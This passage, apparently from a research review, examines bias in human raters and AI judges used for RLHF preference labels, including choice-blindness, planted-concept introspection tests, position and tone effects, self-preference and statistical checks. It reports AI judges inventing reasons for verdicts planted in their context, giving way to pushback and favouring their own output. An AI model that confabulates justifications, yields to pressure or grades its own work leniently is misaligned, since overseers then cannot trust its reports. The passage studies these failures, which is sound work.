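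In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 accepted a false report of its own choice. It first chose B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". After reading that it had preferred A, it wrote that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant". The model caught the other 99 misreports in the pilot.

A model that accepts a misreport may still have detected it. The user asks for arguments in favor of A, and a model trained to follow instructions may supply them without correcting the user. Wu treats failing to object and giving in to pressure as separate weaknesses with different mechanisms, but some of the calm acceptances could also be compliance.

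Wu writes in his abstract that removing the reasons makes blindness surge "from near-zero to over 50%", as if this were typical of the judges. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and it fell in one.

### Whether rereading counts as self-monitoring

Wu also writes in the abstract that the judges rely on "shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring". The test with bare letters doesn't establish this, because the letter was still in the conversation, and a model that only matched text could have found it and objected. DeepSeek-R1 often accepted the misreport anyway, perhaps because it had to contradict only a single letter instead of a paragraph of its own arguments. Wu suggests that the six steady models reread the original responses. Finding the letter would have been simpler, because rereading the responses would show a model which one it had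 picked only if it judged them again and reached the same verdict.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a model's report about its internal state as introspection only if the report is accurate, depends causally on that state and does not come from reading the model's own earlier output. By this standard, finding the letter B in a conversation is not introspection, even if the model does it reliably.

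This limitation does not matter to a developer who wants to catch scrambled records, because a judge that rereads the record is a good check on it. Nine of Wu's models accepted almost no misreports, while his human participants pointed out only 9% of the swaps. The comparison favors the models, since they could see both responses and their own verdict.

When an AI judge's verdict is biased, the record still correctly shows which answer it chose, so rereading the record doesn't reveal the bias. The same is true of a human rater swayed by a suggestion. To report the influence, a judge would need some access to how it reached its verdict.

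### Planted thoughts and planted words

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested for such access by planting a concept in a model's internal activity and asking the model about it. He first recorded the activity pattern for a concept, such as "dust", then added it while the model worked on an unrelated prompt. Because he knew what he had planted, he could check whether the model's report was correct.

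When the prompt explained that someone might inject a thought, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favorable strength and location. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injection. This last test is closer to an AI judge's situation, because ordinary rating prompts don't mention any particular interference.

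Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread before the planted answer, the model more often said it had meant the word, and in the examples he gives it invented a reason for thinking of it. Injecting the concept after the planted word had no such effect.

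The timing suggests that the model used its earlier internal state as well as the text. This check should catch a verdict that the model had no tendency to give. It probably wouldn't catch a verdict caused by a misleading layout, because the layout would have given the model a real tendency toward that verdict. Lindsey tested only Claude models, all released before Claude Sonnet 4.5, and he calls the ability highly unreliable.

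Smaller open models do worse at explaining interference. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 of them by replacing the word "the" with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", each time a model wrote it. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked on an odd word. Fewer than one reply in a thousand said that a word had been swapped. Models that commented on the problem usually blamed a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

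Cetoli also measured how predictable the words following a swap were to each model. They became less predictable in all 19 models, which Cetoli interprets as a sign that the models register the interference internally. But an odd word makes the following text harder to predict no matter who wrote it, so this signal need not involve any self-monitoring. The test was also hard, because the models had no warning and the swaps continued while they tried to describe the problem.

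### Explanations that follow the verdict

Asking the judge to explain its verdict may not reveal an improper influence, because the explanation may simply fit whatever verdict is already in the conversation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) used a random draw from a model's possible answers to settle a choice, then placed that choice in the conversation. The model's later preference matched the choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations followed the choice too. The model would presumably have defended the other option if the draw had gone the other way.

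In a control condition, the model received both a choice and a reason for it in advance, and it reported that reason. So a model can accurately report a reason that is in its context, but it can also produce one when none is there. The developer sees a plausible explanation either way.

Asking for reasons before the verdict avoids this problem, because the judge has no verdict yet to defend. But the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, which Wu mentions as a concern about AI judges. A judge could write about accuracy and still favor a response for its more cheerful tone. In an October 2026 comparison, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), current language models wrote a short explanation before giving each verdict, but irrelevant features of the responses still changed many verdicts.

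### Giving way to disagreement

The 91.4% figure in Wu's experiment measures a different weakness from the one in the calm misreports. The models had access to what they had chosen but switched after one sentence of disagreement. Training on biased labels can teach a model to agree with its user, and a judge built on such a model may have the same tendency.

Some switching is reasonable. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that response A is better, and a person who is right 65% of the time says B is. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence in A should fall to about 45%, so it should switch. If the judge started at 80%, its confidence should fall only to 68%, and it should keep its verdict. Wu didn't measure how sure the models were, so his experiment can't show how many of the switches were unjustified.

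Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did measure it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. A second prompt gave advice from a fictitious AI system, along with that system's stated accuracy. This prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

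| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | Sometimes | Never |
| Supporting | Almost never | Never |

The model was less likely to change its first answer when that answer was displayed, even though the display added no evidence about the city. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice. Even when the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss on a question with two options, the model changed its answer after opposing advice more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

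These two tendencies could explain why the same judges in Wu's experiment resisted a calm misreport but gave in to open disagreement. A model tends to keep a verdict it can see, but it gives too much weight to an opposing opinion. The size of the effect depends on the situation, since Gemma kept its visible answer most of the time and Wu's models rarely did. Kumaran and colleagues asked about latitude, which has a right answer, and invited the model to change its answer "if you want", whereas Wu told the models to reconsider.

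In another test, Kumaran and colleagues displayed a wrong answer as if it were the model's own. The question asked which of two numbers was even, so the mistake was easy to detect. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. It was therefore checking the answer against the question, not just copying it. A judge comparing two similar responses has no such fact to check, so it would probably keep a planted verdict more often.

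Wu reports that models accepted a misreport more readily when their first preference was weak. However, he measured weakness indirectly, counting a preference as weak if the model had chosen the response that the original human rater rejected. A model can disagree with a human rater and still be confident. Kumaran and colleagues provide better support for the same idea. The more confident their model was at the start, the less often it changed its answer.

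### Order, labels and wording in the judge's prompt

In ordinary use, an AI judge reads one prompt and answers once, and nobody misreports its verdict or argues with it, so the main risk comes from the prompt. The tweet experiments showed that task layout can change AI models' labels more than people's.

Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports tests of models from around 2025 by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Across eight models, judges chose B about 61% of the time when the options were labeled "Response A" and "Response B". On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a bonus of 0.45, more than twice the bonus people in PRISM-X gave to the last panel. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift the preference by 5 to 10 points. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced it by 4 to 7 points but did not remove it.

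The answer scale also affected the ratings. Models rated the sexism of one text at an average of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 when they answered with letters from A to E. Padolsey suggests that models associate high numbers with quality, as in a five-star review, and so are less likely to give a bad trait a high number.

Telling AI judges to avoid position bias can make the bias worse. With the "(A)" and "(B)" labels, this instruction increased the models' preference for the second option by more than five points, though it had different effects with other labels. The essay gives few details of the experiments, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but developers shouldn't assume that a judge will ignore a feature because the prompt tells it to.

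Newer AI judges are less affected by the order in which they see two responses. Lukassen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They sent the original prompts twice to see how often a judge changed its verdict by chance, and counted only the changes beyond that. Swapping the two responses changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for the two older judges, but at most 6 for any of the newer ones. A claim that most people preferred one of the responses also had little effect on the newer judges.

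The 2026 judges have not become better at ignoring tone or invented citations. Rewriting a response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still changed many of their verdicts, as did adding an invented reference to the better response. Averaged over all the tests, irrelevant changes affected 8.6% to 11.3% of their verdicts, about the same as GPT-4o's 8.7%. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) similarly found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several biases.

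Some of these reactions may be good judgment. The AI model that wrote the emotional versions may also have made them less clear. A judge may also be right to penalize a response for an implausible citation. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded responses with added filler, while all five newer judges penalized them despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore length. That penalty could also reflect a real difference in quality, since a user has to read the filler. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only human judgments of the same items, or tests with real citations, could settle these questions.

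### Cheaper judges and shared mistakes

Switching to a different kind of judge can undo the progress in reducing order effects. Typed decision models, which became available in 2026, return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them, which cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models in the same comparison. All eight changed verdicts when the responses swapped places, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore the order.

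Two of the eight are converted versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the language models in the comparison, so they can be compared with the original. A claim that most people preferred the worse response changed 6% of the original model's verdicts, but 26% and 27% of the verdicts from the two converted versions. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the form of the request or the missing explanation caused the difference.

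A verdict's probability partly predicts whether an irrelevant change will reverse it. In most of the tests, such a change reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. This supports the idea that verdicts on close pairs are the easiest to change. However, emotional tone and citations on the better response reversed even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone lowered the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

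An influence can also change a judge's probability without changing its verdict. For several kinds of change, the typical judge kept the same verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts. These shifts would not affect training on verdicts, but a developer who used the probability as a reward would pass them on to the trained model.

Adding a second judge may not help much, because judges that make the same mistakes will agree with one another, just as human raters do after seeing the same wrong suggestion. The typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. The 2026 language models also repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts when given the same prompts about everyday questions again. This makes them reliable in the technical sense, but it doesn't show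 that their verdicts are valid.

### Judges of their own work

An AI judge may also favor its own responses, a bias called self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse. Self-preference is also a systematic error, but it comes from the judge rather than from the wording or layout of the question.

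Evidence from late 2026 supports this. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that in research tasks the models preferred their own output to better human work.

Besides favoritism, a model's standard of quality could explain why it overrates its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored about 65% on average in an earlier round of the project. A model that leaves out something Epoch's staff consider important may not notice the omission when grading either, and would then overrate its own work without recognizing it as its own. Having each model grade equally flawed work by other models would help separate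 the two explanations. If it grades that work just as generously, the problem is its standard of quality.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Using a judge from another model family should reduce favoritism, and a jury from several families, like the three models that sorted the replies in Cetoli's test, should at least dilute it. Neither would do much about blind spots that all the families share, and the correlation of 0.95 suggests that these are common.

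## Detecting the shift from outside: repeated questions, varied wording and statistical tests

If neither raters nor AI judges can reliably report what influenced them, developers have to look for the influence in the labels. Most developers already check how often raters agree and how well the reward model predicts labels it was not trained on, but both figures can improve while the labels get worse.

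### Agreement and held-out accuracy

Seeing the same AI suggestion can make raters agree with each other more without making them right more often, as the earlier calculation showed. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, found a similar pattern among 77 crowd workers who rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Workers could enter any number as a rating. About half, chosen at random, also saw a standard reply to the same conversation that had been assigned a value of 100.

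When both questions appeared on the same screen, this anchor raised the average rating from 58.9 to 72.9. It also raised agreement from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the questions appeared on separate screens, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for readability. These figures are uncertain because each group had only 18 to 22 workers.

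Some of the extra agreement may be a real improvement, since a standard reply tells everyone what 100 means. Some may come from workers drifting toward the same number. The experiment can't separate these two effects because the number and the reply always appeared together. A developer who looked only at agreement would not know that the ratings had moved by 14 points.

Developers usually split one dataset into training labels and held-out test labels for a reward model, so both come from the same page, instructions and deadlines. In the tax example, 64.6% of hurried raters preferred the confident answer that left out an exception. A reward model that learned this error will score higher on hurried test labels than one that ranks the careful answer first, because it will match 64.6% of the labels for this pair instead of 35.4%.

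A bias can even raise a reward model's accuracy in predicting labels. If raters have no preference between two responses, no model can predict their labels more than half the time. But if the layout adds 0.5 to the margin of the longer response, 62% of raters will choose it, and a reward model that has learned to favor length will predict their labels correctly 62% of the time.

### Comparison with a clean reference

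Accuracy can fail to reveal errors in the training labels even when the test labels are unaffected. In Wu's experiment, flipping 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. A developer with only the flawed labels would not see even this drop, because they would have no earlier figure for comparison.

Comparing the model with a clean one pair by pair reveals more. McNemar's test compares the number of test pairs that only the clean model gets right with the number that only the other model gets right. If the flips did no harm, the two counts should be about equal. With 10% of labels flipped, the models ranked about 970 of the 8,552 test pairs differently. The clean model got about 77 more pairs right, equivalent to the 0.9-point loss in accuracy. Chance alone would typically produce a lead of about 31 pairs in either direction.

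| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy | Comparisons in which McNemar's test detected a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |

Wu made 25 such comparisons at each level, pairing each of five clean models with each of five corrupted ones. He also used a test that considers several retrained models together, and with five models it clearly detected even the 10% flips. Wu did not compare two clean models as a control. Two clean models that started from different random settings would also disagree on some pairs, so it is unclear how often McNemar's test would raise a false alarm.

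Wu notes that developers normally have neither several retrained models nor a reference known to be clean. Retraining mostly takes computing time, although production reward models are often a hundred or more times larger than the one in this test. A clean reference is harder to get, because someone has to collect labels under conditions known not to distort them, and a developer with enough such labels would train on them. Retraining five times on the same flawed labels would not provide a clean reference, since all five models would learn the same flaw. Even Wu's clean models learned from HH-RLHF labels, 10–15% of which he estimates are noise.

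A developer can more easily collect two sets of labels under different conditions and compare them. A difference would show that the conditions affect the labels, but not which set is closer to the truth.

### Varying the question on purpose

Each way of varying the question detects some influences and misses others.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Give a rater the same item again later | Careless or unstable answers | Any influence or misreading present both times |
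| Randomly assign raters to two wordings | An average difference between the wordings | Influences the wordings share, and which wording is better |
| Reverse the order of the responses | An advantage for one position | Biases toward features of the response, such as length |
| Test whether groups read a criterion alike | A group that applies the criterion differently | A misreading common to every group |

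Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between, so that raters don't answer from memory. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling job. They consider 15 to 20 repeated items enough to judge an individual rater, which seems optimistic. A rater who gives the same verdict 80% of the time in the long run would typically score between 71% and 89% on 20 items. Twenty items are therefore enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary raters.

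A changed answer also doesn't prove that the rater had no preference. If the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model occurs within each rater, and P is her chance of choosing response A, then

chance of the same verdict twice = P² + (1 − P)²

She repeats her verdict 91% of the time when the margin is 3.0, but only 61% of the time when it is 1.0. Under Ghafouri and colleagues' formal framework, people with a genuine preference should answer the same way almost every time. In the model that produced these percentages, that holds only for clear preferences, so a developer who discards inconsistent answers will mostly discard close pairs.

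The same formula shows how a bias can pass the test. A rater with no preference repeats her verdict 50% of the time on a neutral page. If the layout adds 2.0 to one response's margin, she repeats it 79% of the time and looks more reliable, because the layout swayed her both times.

Repeated questions also can't detect a misreading that a rater applies consistently, as with the raters who took "helpful" to mean informative or emotionally supportive. They would miss a lasting change in a rater, such as the one Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict for distressed raters, if it began before the first answer.

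Randomly assigning raters to two wordings can detect influences that act the same way every time, as long as one wording exerts them more strongly than the other. Each rater sees only one version, so no items need to be repeated. If one wording gives response A 73% of the labels and the other gives it 62%, about 280 independent labels per wording provide an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 3,500 per wording. Developers can pool many pairs to reach these numbers, but they need to predict which kind of response the wording favors. For example, a wording that favors longer responses will raise the share of labels they win but may not change the share won by the left-hand response.

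The two wordings must also have the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues reject the pair "accurate" and "accurate and complete" because the second adds a criterion. They accept "harmfulness" and "dangerous", which is more debatable, since an insulting joke can be harmful without being dangerous. Raters who scored the joke differently under the two wordings might just be answering two different questions correctly.

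Reversing the order of two responses avoids this problem because the content stays the same. But a rater who sees both orders will change some of her verdicts by chance. The developer therefore also needs to repeat some pairs in the original order, much as Lukassen and colleagues sent AI judges the same prompt twice, and count only the extra changes under reversal as an effect of order.

Finding a misread criterion takes a different method. Psychologists compare people from two groups who give similar scores overall and look for items the groups still score differently. Suppose two groups of raters give chatbot responses the same average score for helpfulness, but one scores replies to grieving users much higher. That group may be counting emotional support as help, or it may just value these replies more, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest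 interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criterion. Self-reports are more promising here than for measuring the effect of a layout, because people can often describe the features they deliberately weighed.

Developers who run these tests on simulated raters to save money could find effects of wording or layout that people don't show, or miss ones that they do. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each human participant in a copy of the experiment. It roughly reproduced people's overall ranking of the four models, but it predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own consistency would allow, and it exaggerated the effect of position.

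### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these ideas to two existing datasets. They looked for similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%). In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), where 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, 240 of 673 pairs were inconsistent (35.7%).

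The PRISM figure mixes different kinds of pairs. Almost all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, so in more than half the rater had scored two different texts. The figure also depends heavily on which pairs are included. A check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold as the main result but covers 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the larger set probably includes competing responses to a single prompt, which PRISM asked people to tell apart.

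In the strictest comparison, which covers 44 inconsistent pairs where the prompt, response and model were identical, the scores differed by 35 points on average. These pairs include the ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello". The differences are too large to dismiss as small slider movements. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recommend treating scores within about 5 to 10 points of each other as ties, partly because of how people rated duplicate responses.

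However, the 44 pairs may not all show someone changing their mind over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two replies from the same model. A model could easily produce the same short greeting twice, so some of the pairs may be two copies shown on one screen. A person who scored those copies differently may have thought that one had to score higher. Identical text can also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a good reply to a first greeting but a poor one if the user has already asked for something.

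The 44 pairs can't show how common such changes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they see this as support for the categories. But they had used the type of content to help decide the category, so the pattern partly results from their method.

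### Seven pairs of prompts

The 673 comparisons in the PluriHarms result come from many raters but only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher assessed the pairs and considered only three equivalent. In each of the other four, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful. For example, one asked how to gain the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16.

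A rater who noticed such a difference should have given different scores. By the appendix's definitions, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 comparisons, which is what the researcher expected. Yet the 35.7% figure counts these as inconsistent, and they make up about 44% of the 240 inconsistent pairs. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definitions would imply about 370 inconsistent pairs instead of 240.)

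The three equivalent pairs are better evidence.

| Topic | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app and reactor prompts have similar shares of large differences, but the differences for the app prompts nearly cancel out, as they would if raters were simply unsure. The average for the reactor prompts falls by 15 points, which suggests that the second wording led many people to see less harm. That drop is stronger evidence than the one rater who went from 100 to 0, since a single answer like that could be a slip.

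The two reactor prompts are less clearly the same request. One is for steps to override the reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other is for a plan to maximize power output by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns. An engineer might consider them equally dangerous, but someone without an engineer's knowledge could take the second for an ordinary request about efficiency. Nobody rated the same prompt twice either, so the study can't show how much of the difference between a person's two scores came from the wording.

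Ghafouri and colleagues ran a follow-up survey with 15 people and two pairs of equivalent prompts. The average score shifted noticeably for one pair and less clearly for the other. Two participants (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart. The survey is too small to establish how common wording effects are.

### Whether the raters were just careless

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies reflect more than careless reading, which could explain many of these results without any deeper problem with preferences. They say the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently. The inconsistencies also depend on the wording and type of content, they say, which they would not expect from careless answers alone.

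The paper gives no separate results for people who passed attention checks, so the first part of this reply is hard to judge. The table gives some support for the second part, because only 5% of raters gave very different scores to the harmless Goldman Sachs questions, so most were not moving the slider at random. But people can read a simple question properly and skim a technical one. In PRISM, many of the inconsistent scores were for greetings and thanks, where a bored rater might stop paying attention. Repeating an item with a reminder to read carefully would help show whether carelessness is the cause, because the inconsistency should then shrink.

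### Consistency, severity and the flipped verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters are more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If this is right, unstable answers bias the average toward leniency as well as adding random error.

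One obvious concern is that a person who scores everything near 100 will look consistent automatically. The appendix addresses this by measuring inconsistency relative to each rater's own habits:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within one theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random

The themes are kinds of harm, such as self-harm or invasion of privacy. Someone who scores everything between 95 and 100 has little variance either within a theme or overall, so the ratio of the two will be close to 1. That counts as no more consistent than chance, so the simplest version of the concern fails.

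A subtler version of the problem remains, because a strict rater can reach the top of the scale on serious themes while still giving low scores elsewhere. Suppose two raters each score half of the prompts, all harmless, at 10. The other half cover serious themes, each with five prompts of increasing severity. In each theme, the strict rater gives scores of 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, while the lenient one gives 30, 40, 60, 75 and 95. Their ratios for a serious theme are about 0.04 and 0.76. By this measure, the strict rater is far more consistent, even if each rater would repeat their own scores exactly when asked again.

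The ratio therefore measures how similarly someone scores different prompts on the same theme, and is not a repeat test. Li and colleagues generated these prompts at levels ranging from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who reacts mainly to the topic will have a low ratio, while one who notices how serious each request is may have a high one. In the paper's statistical model, themes account for about half of the remaining variance in the ratio and raters for about a ninth, so the ratio is a weak basis for labeling individual raters unreliable.

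This matters for the paper's claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

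Seventeen out of 150 prompts is 11.3%, not 18.6%. The larger figure apparently includes the 11 prompts that changed when the inconsistent raters were kept, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The filter also removed half of the raters.

Some verdicts would probably change whichever half of the raters Li and colleagues removed. They deliberately chose many borderline prompts, intending 64% of the dataset to come from the three middle levels of harm. On such prompts, replacing a few raters can easily change the majority among five. Repeatedly removing a random half of the raters would show how many verdicts would change by chance, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

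Even if more verdicts flip than chance would produce, the new ones may not be better. The filter favors strict raters, and some of the people it removes may just hold more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve a reward model. Asking the same 100 people to rate a sample of the prompts again would at least show whether the raters with high ratios are the ones who change their answers.

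## Designing the question to reduce or control the shift

A developer who detects a shift in the labels can try to prevent it by changing how raters work, or correct for it while training the reward model. There are four main strategies.

| Strategy | Assumption | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the conditions | The influence can favor each response equally often | Very little for order, more for wording | Follows from arithmetic; position effects on people are small anyway |
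| Equip raters better | Errors come from missing information, tools or time | Slower labeling | One comparison of three labeling protocols |
| Fit raters to the learning rule | Raters' values stay fixed while their answers change | Training time and fatigue | Small experiments with a simple game |
| Model the error | Errors follow a pattern that the model can express | Records of the conditions, some computing | Mostly recovery from errors that researchers added |

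### Balancing the conditions

The easiest remedy is counterbalancing, or varying an influence so that it favors each response equally often. Suppose response A is short, response B is long, and A has a true margin of 0.3 over B. Without any bias, 57.4% of raters would choose A. The table shows what happens if the response on the right gets a bonus of 0.4, and if the longer response also gets a bonus of 0.5.

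| Bonus for | A's share on the left | A's share on the right | Each order half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right-hand response | 47.5% | 66.8% | 57.2% |
| The right-hand response and the longer one | 35.4% | 55.0% | 45.2% |

Balancing the order almost completely cancels the position bonus but doesn't reduce the length bonus. B is still longer after the two responses swap places, so it ranks first even though A is better.

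Developers could balance an AI suggestion the same way, by having it favor each response half the time. But the suggestion would then carry no information, so removing it would be simpler.

Showing each of two wordings to half the raters averages their answers, but the average is not necessarily neutral. If equal numbers of people had read the two versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 47% would have chosen the program with the certain outcome. A reward model trained on those answers would score the two programs almost equally, even though people clearly preferred one program under the first wording and the other under the second. Developers who vary the wording should therefore record which version each rater saw.

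Some researchers also try to make the question less suggestive. In a study of preferences about self-driving cars, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) used labels for the two options instead of arrows or words such as "first" and "left". This takes no extra work, but raters still see one option before the other, so it can supplement a random order but not replace it.

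Developers can correct for a bias toward long responses after the labeling. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, subtracts a penalty proportional to the response's length from the reward model's score. Developers have to choose the size of the penalty, and one that is too large will penalize useful detail.

### More information and better tools

Raters who can't check a claim may choose the response that sounds right. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested whether more help leads to better labels. The same raters labeled three similar sets of response pairs, each under a different protocol:

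- **Basic:** raters saw only the conversation and the two responses.
- **With notes:** they also saw AI-generated notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, the qualities a user would want, and how to judge that particular pair.
- **Full protocol:** they could also use search engines and other AI models. They had to search the web when checking facts and have an AI model run any code, but they could not leave the verdict to the AI.

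The researchers started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 on standard benchmarks. Adding the basic labels raised the average by 0.4 points, the labels made with notes raised it by 1.1, and those from the full protocol raised it by 3.2.

Only the last gain is convincing. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, which is more than the gain from the basic labels and nearly as much as the extra gain from the notes. The full protocol also changed several things at once. Raters who search the web and test code probably spend longer on each pair, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

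Part of the benchmark average comes from tasks with right answers, such as math and coding, where tools should help most, so the result is weaker evidence about matters of taste. The notes could even introduce a new bias there, because a guideline to value brevity would push all raters' labels in the same direction.

Still, the project gives some reason to spend money on better labels rather than more labels. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs from public sources did not improve on the initial reward model. In another test, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone added 0.1 points, while filtering with human raters added 2.3.

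### Letting raters discuss a pair

Discussion is another way to give raters information. Suppose each of three raters has a 70% chance of knowing whether a response is correct. If they vote independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they talk first, and anyone who knows the answer can convince the others, the group is right 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). But if the most confident rater always prevails, the group is right only 70% of the time, and all three labels reflect one person's judgment.

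Discussion should therefore help most when raters can prove a point to one another, for example by pointing out an exception that a tax answer left out. They can't prove that one tone of voice is better than another, so if they come to agree, it may be because one rater raised a consideration the others had missed, or because the others just gave way.

A developer can measure how discussion changes raters' verdicts by recording each rater's private verdict before and after it. This shows whether raters move toward the correct answer on pairs where that answer is known, but only whether they move on other pairs. When estimating how certain the result is, the developer should also count a group's three verdicts as closer to one independent label than to three.

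The case for letting raters discuss a question is different when they hold authority, as in Coyne's "mini-legislature", because hearing one another's reasons is then arguably part of making the decision.

### Teaching raters the rule that the algorithm assumes

Every method of learning from preferences assumes something about how people choose. When the assumption is wrong, researchers usually change the algorithm. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change the raters' answers to fit the assumption.

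Their participants compared short stretches of driving in a grid-based game. Each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the game. The study considers three rules that people might use to compare two stretches:

- **Partial return:** the points earned during the stretch.
- **Regret:** how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.
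- **Change in expected return:** the points earned plus any improvement in the vehicle's prospects. This gives the same ranking as regret unless chance affects where the vehicle goes.

Partial return and regret can strongly favor opposite choices. Suppose the destination is six moves away. Path A goes three moves away from it and collects the only two coins, for a total of −1. Path B goes three moves toward it and collects nothing, for a total of −3. A leads by 2 points on partial return, so a Bradley–Terry model based on that rule predicts that 88% of people will choose A. But A ends nine moves from the destination and can finish with at most 40 points, while B can finish with 44. B therefore leads by 4 points on regret, and a model based on regret predicts that 98% of people will choose B. If raters judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm could wrongly learn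 that coins are bad.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people toward a chosen rule. They displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to calculate one of these quantities, or reworded the question. In every experiment, they taught participants the point values first and assigned them to groups at random.

| Method | Target rule | People in group / control group | Did labels move toward the rule? | Learned reward function |
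|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Displayed numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
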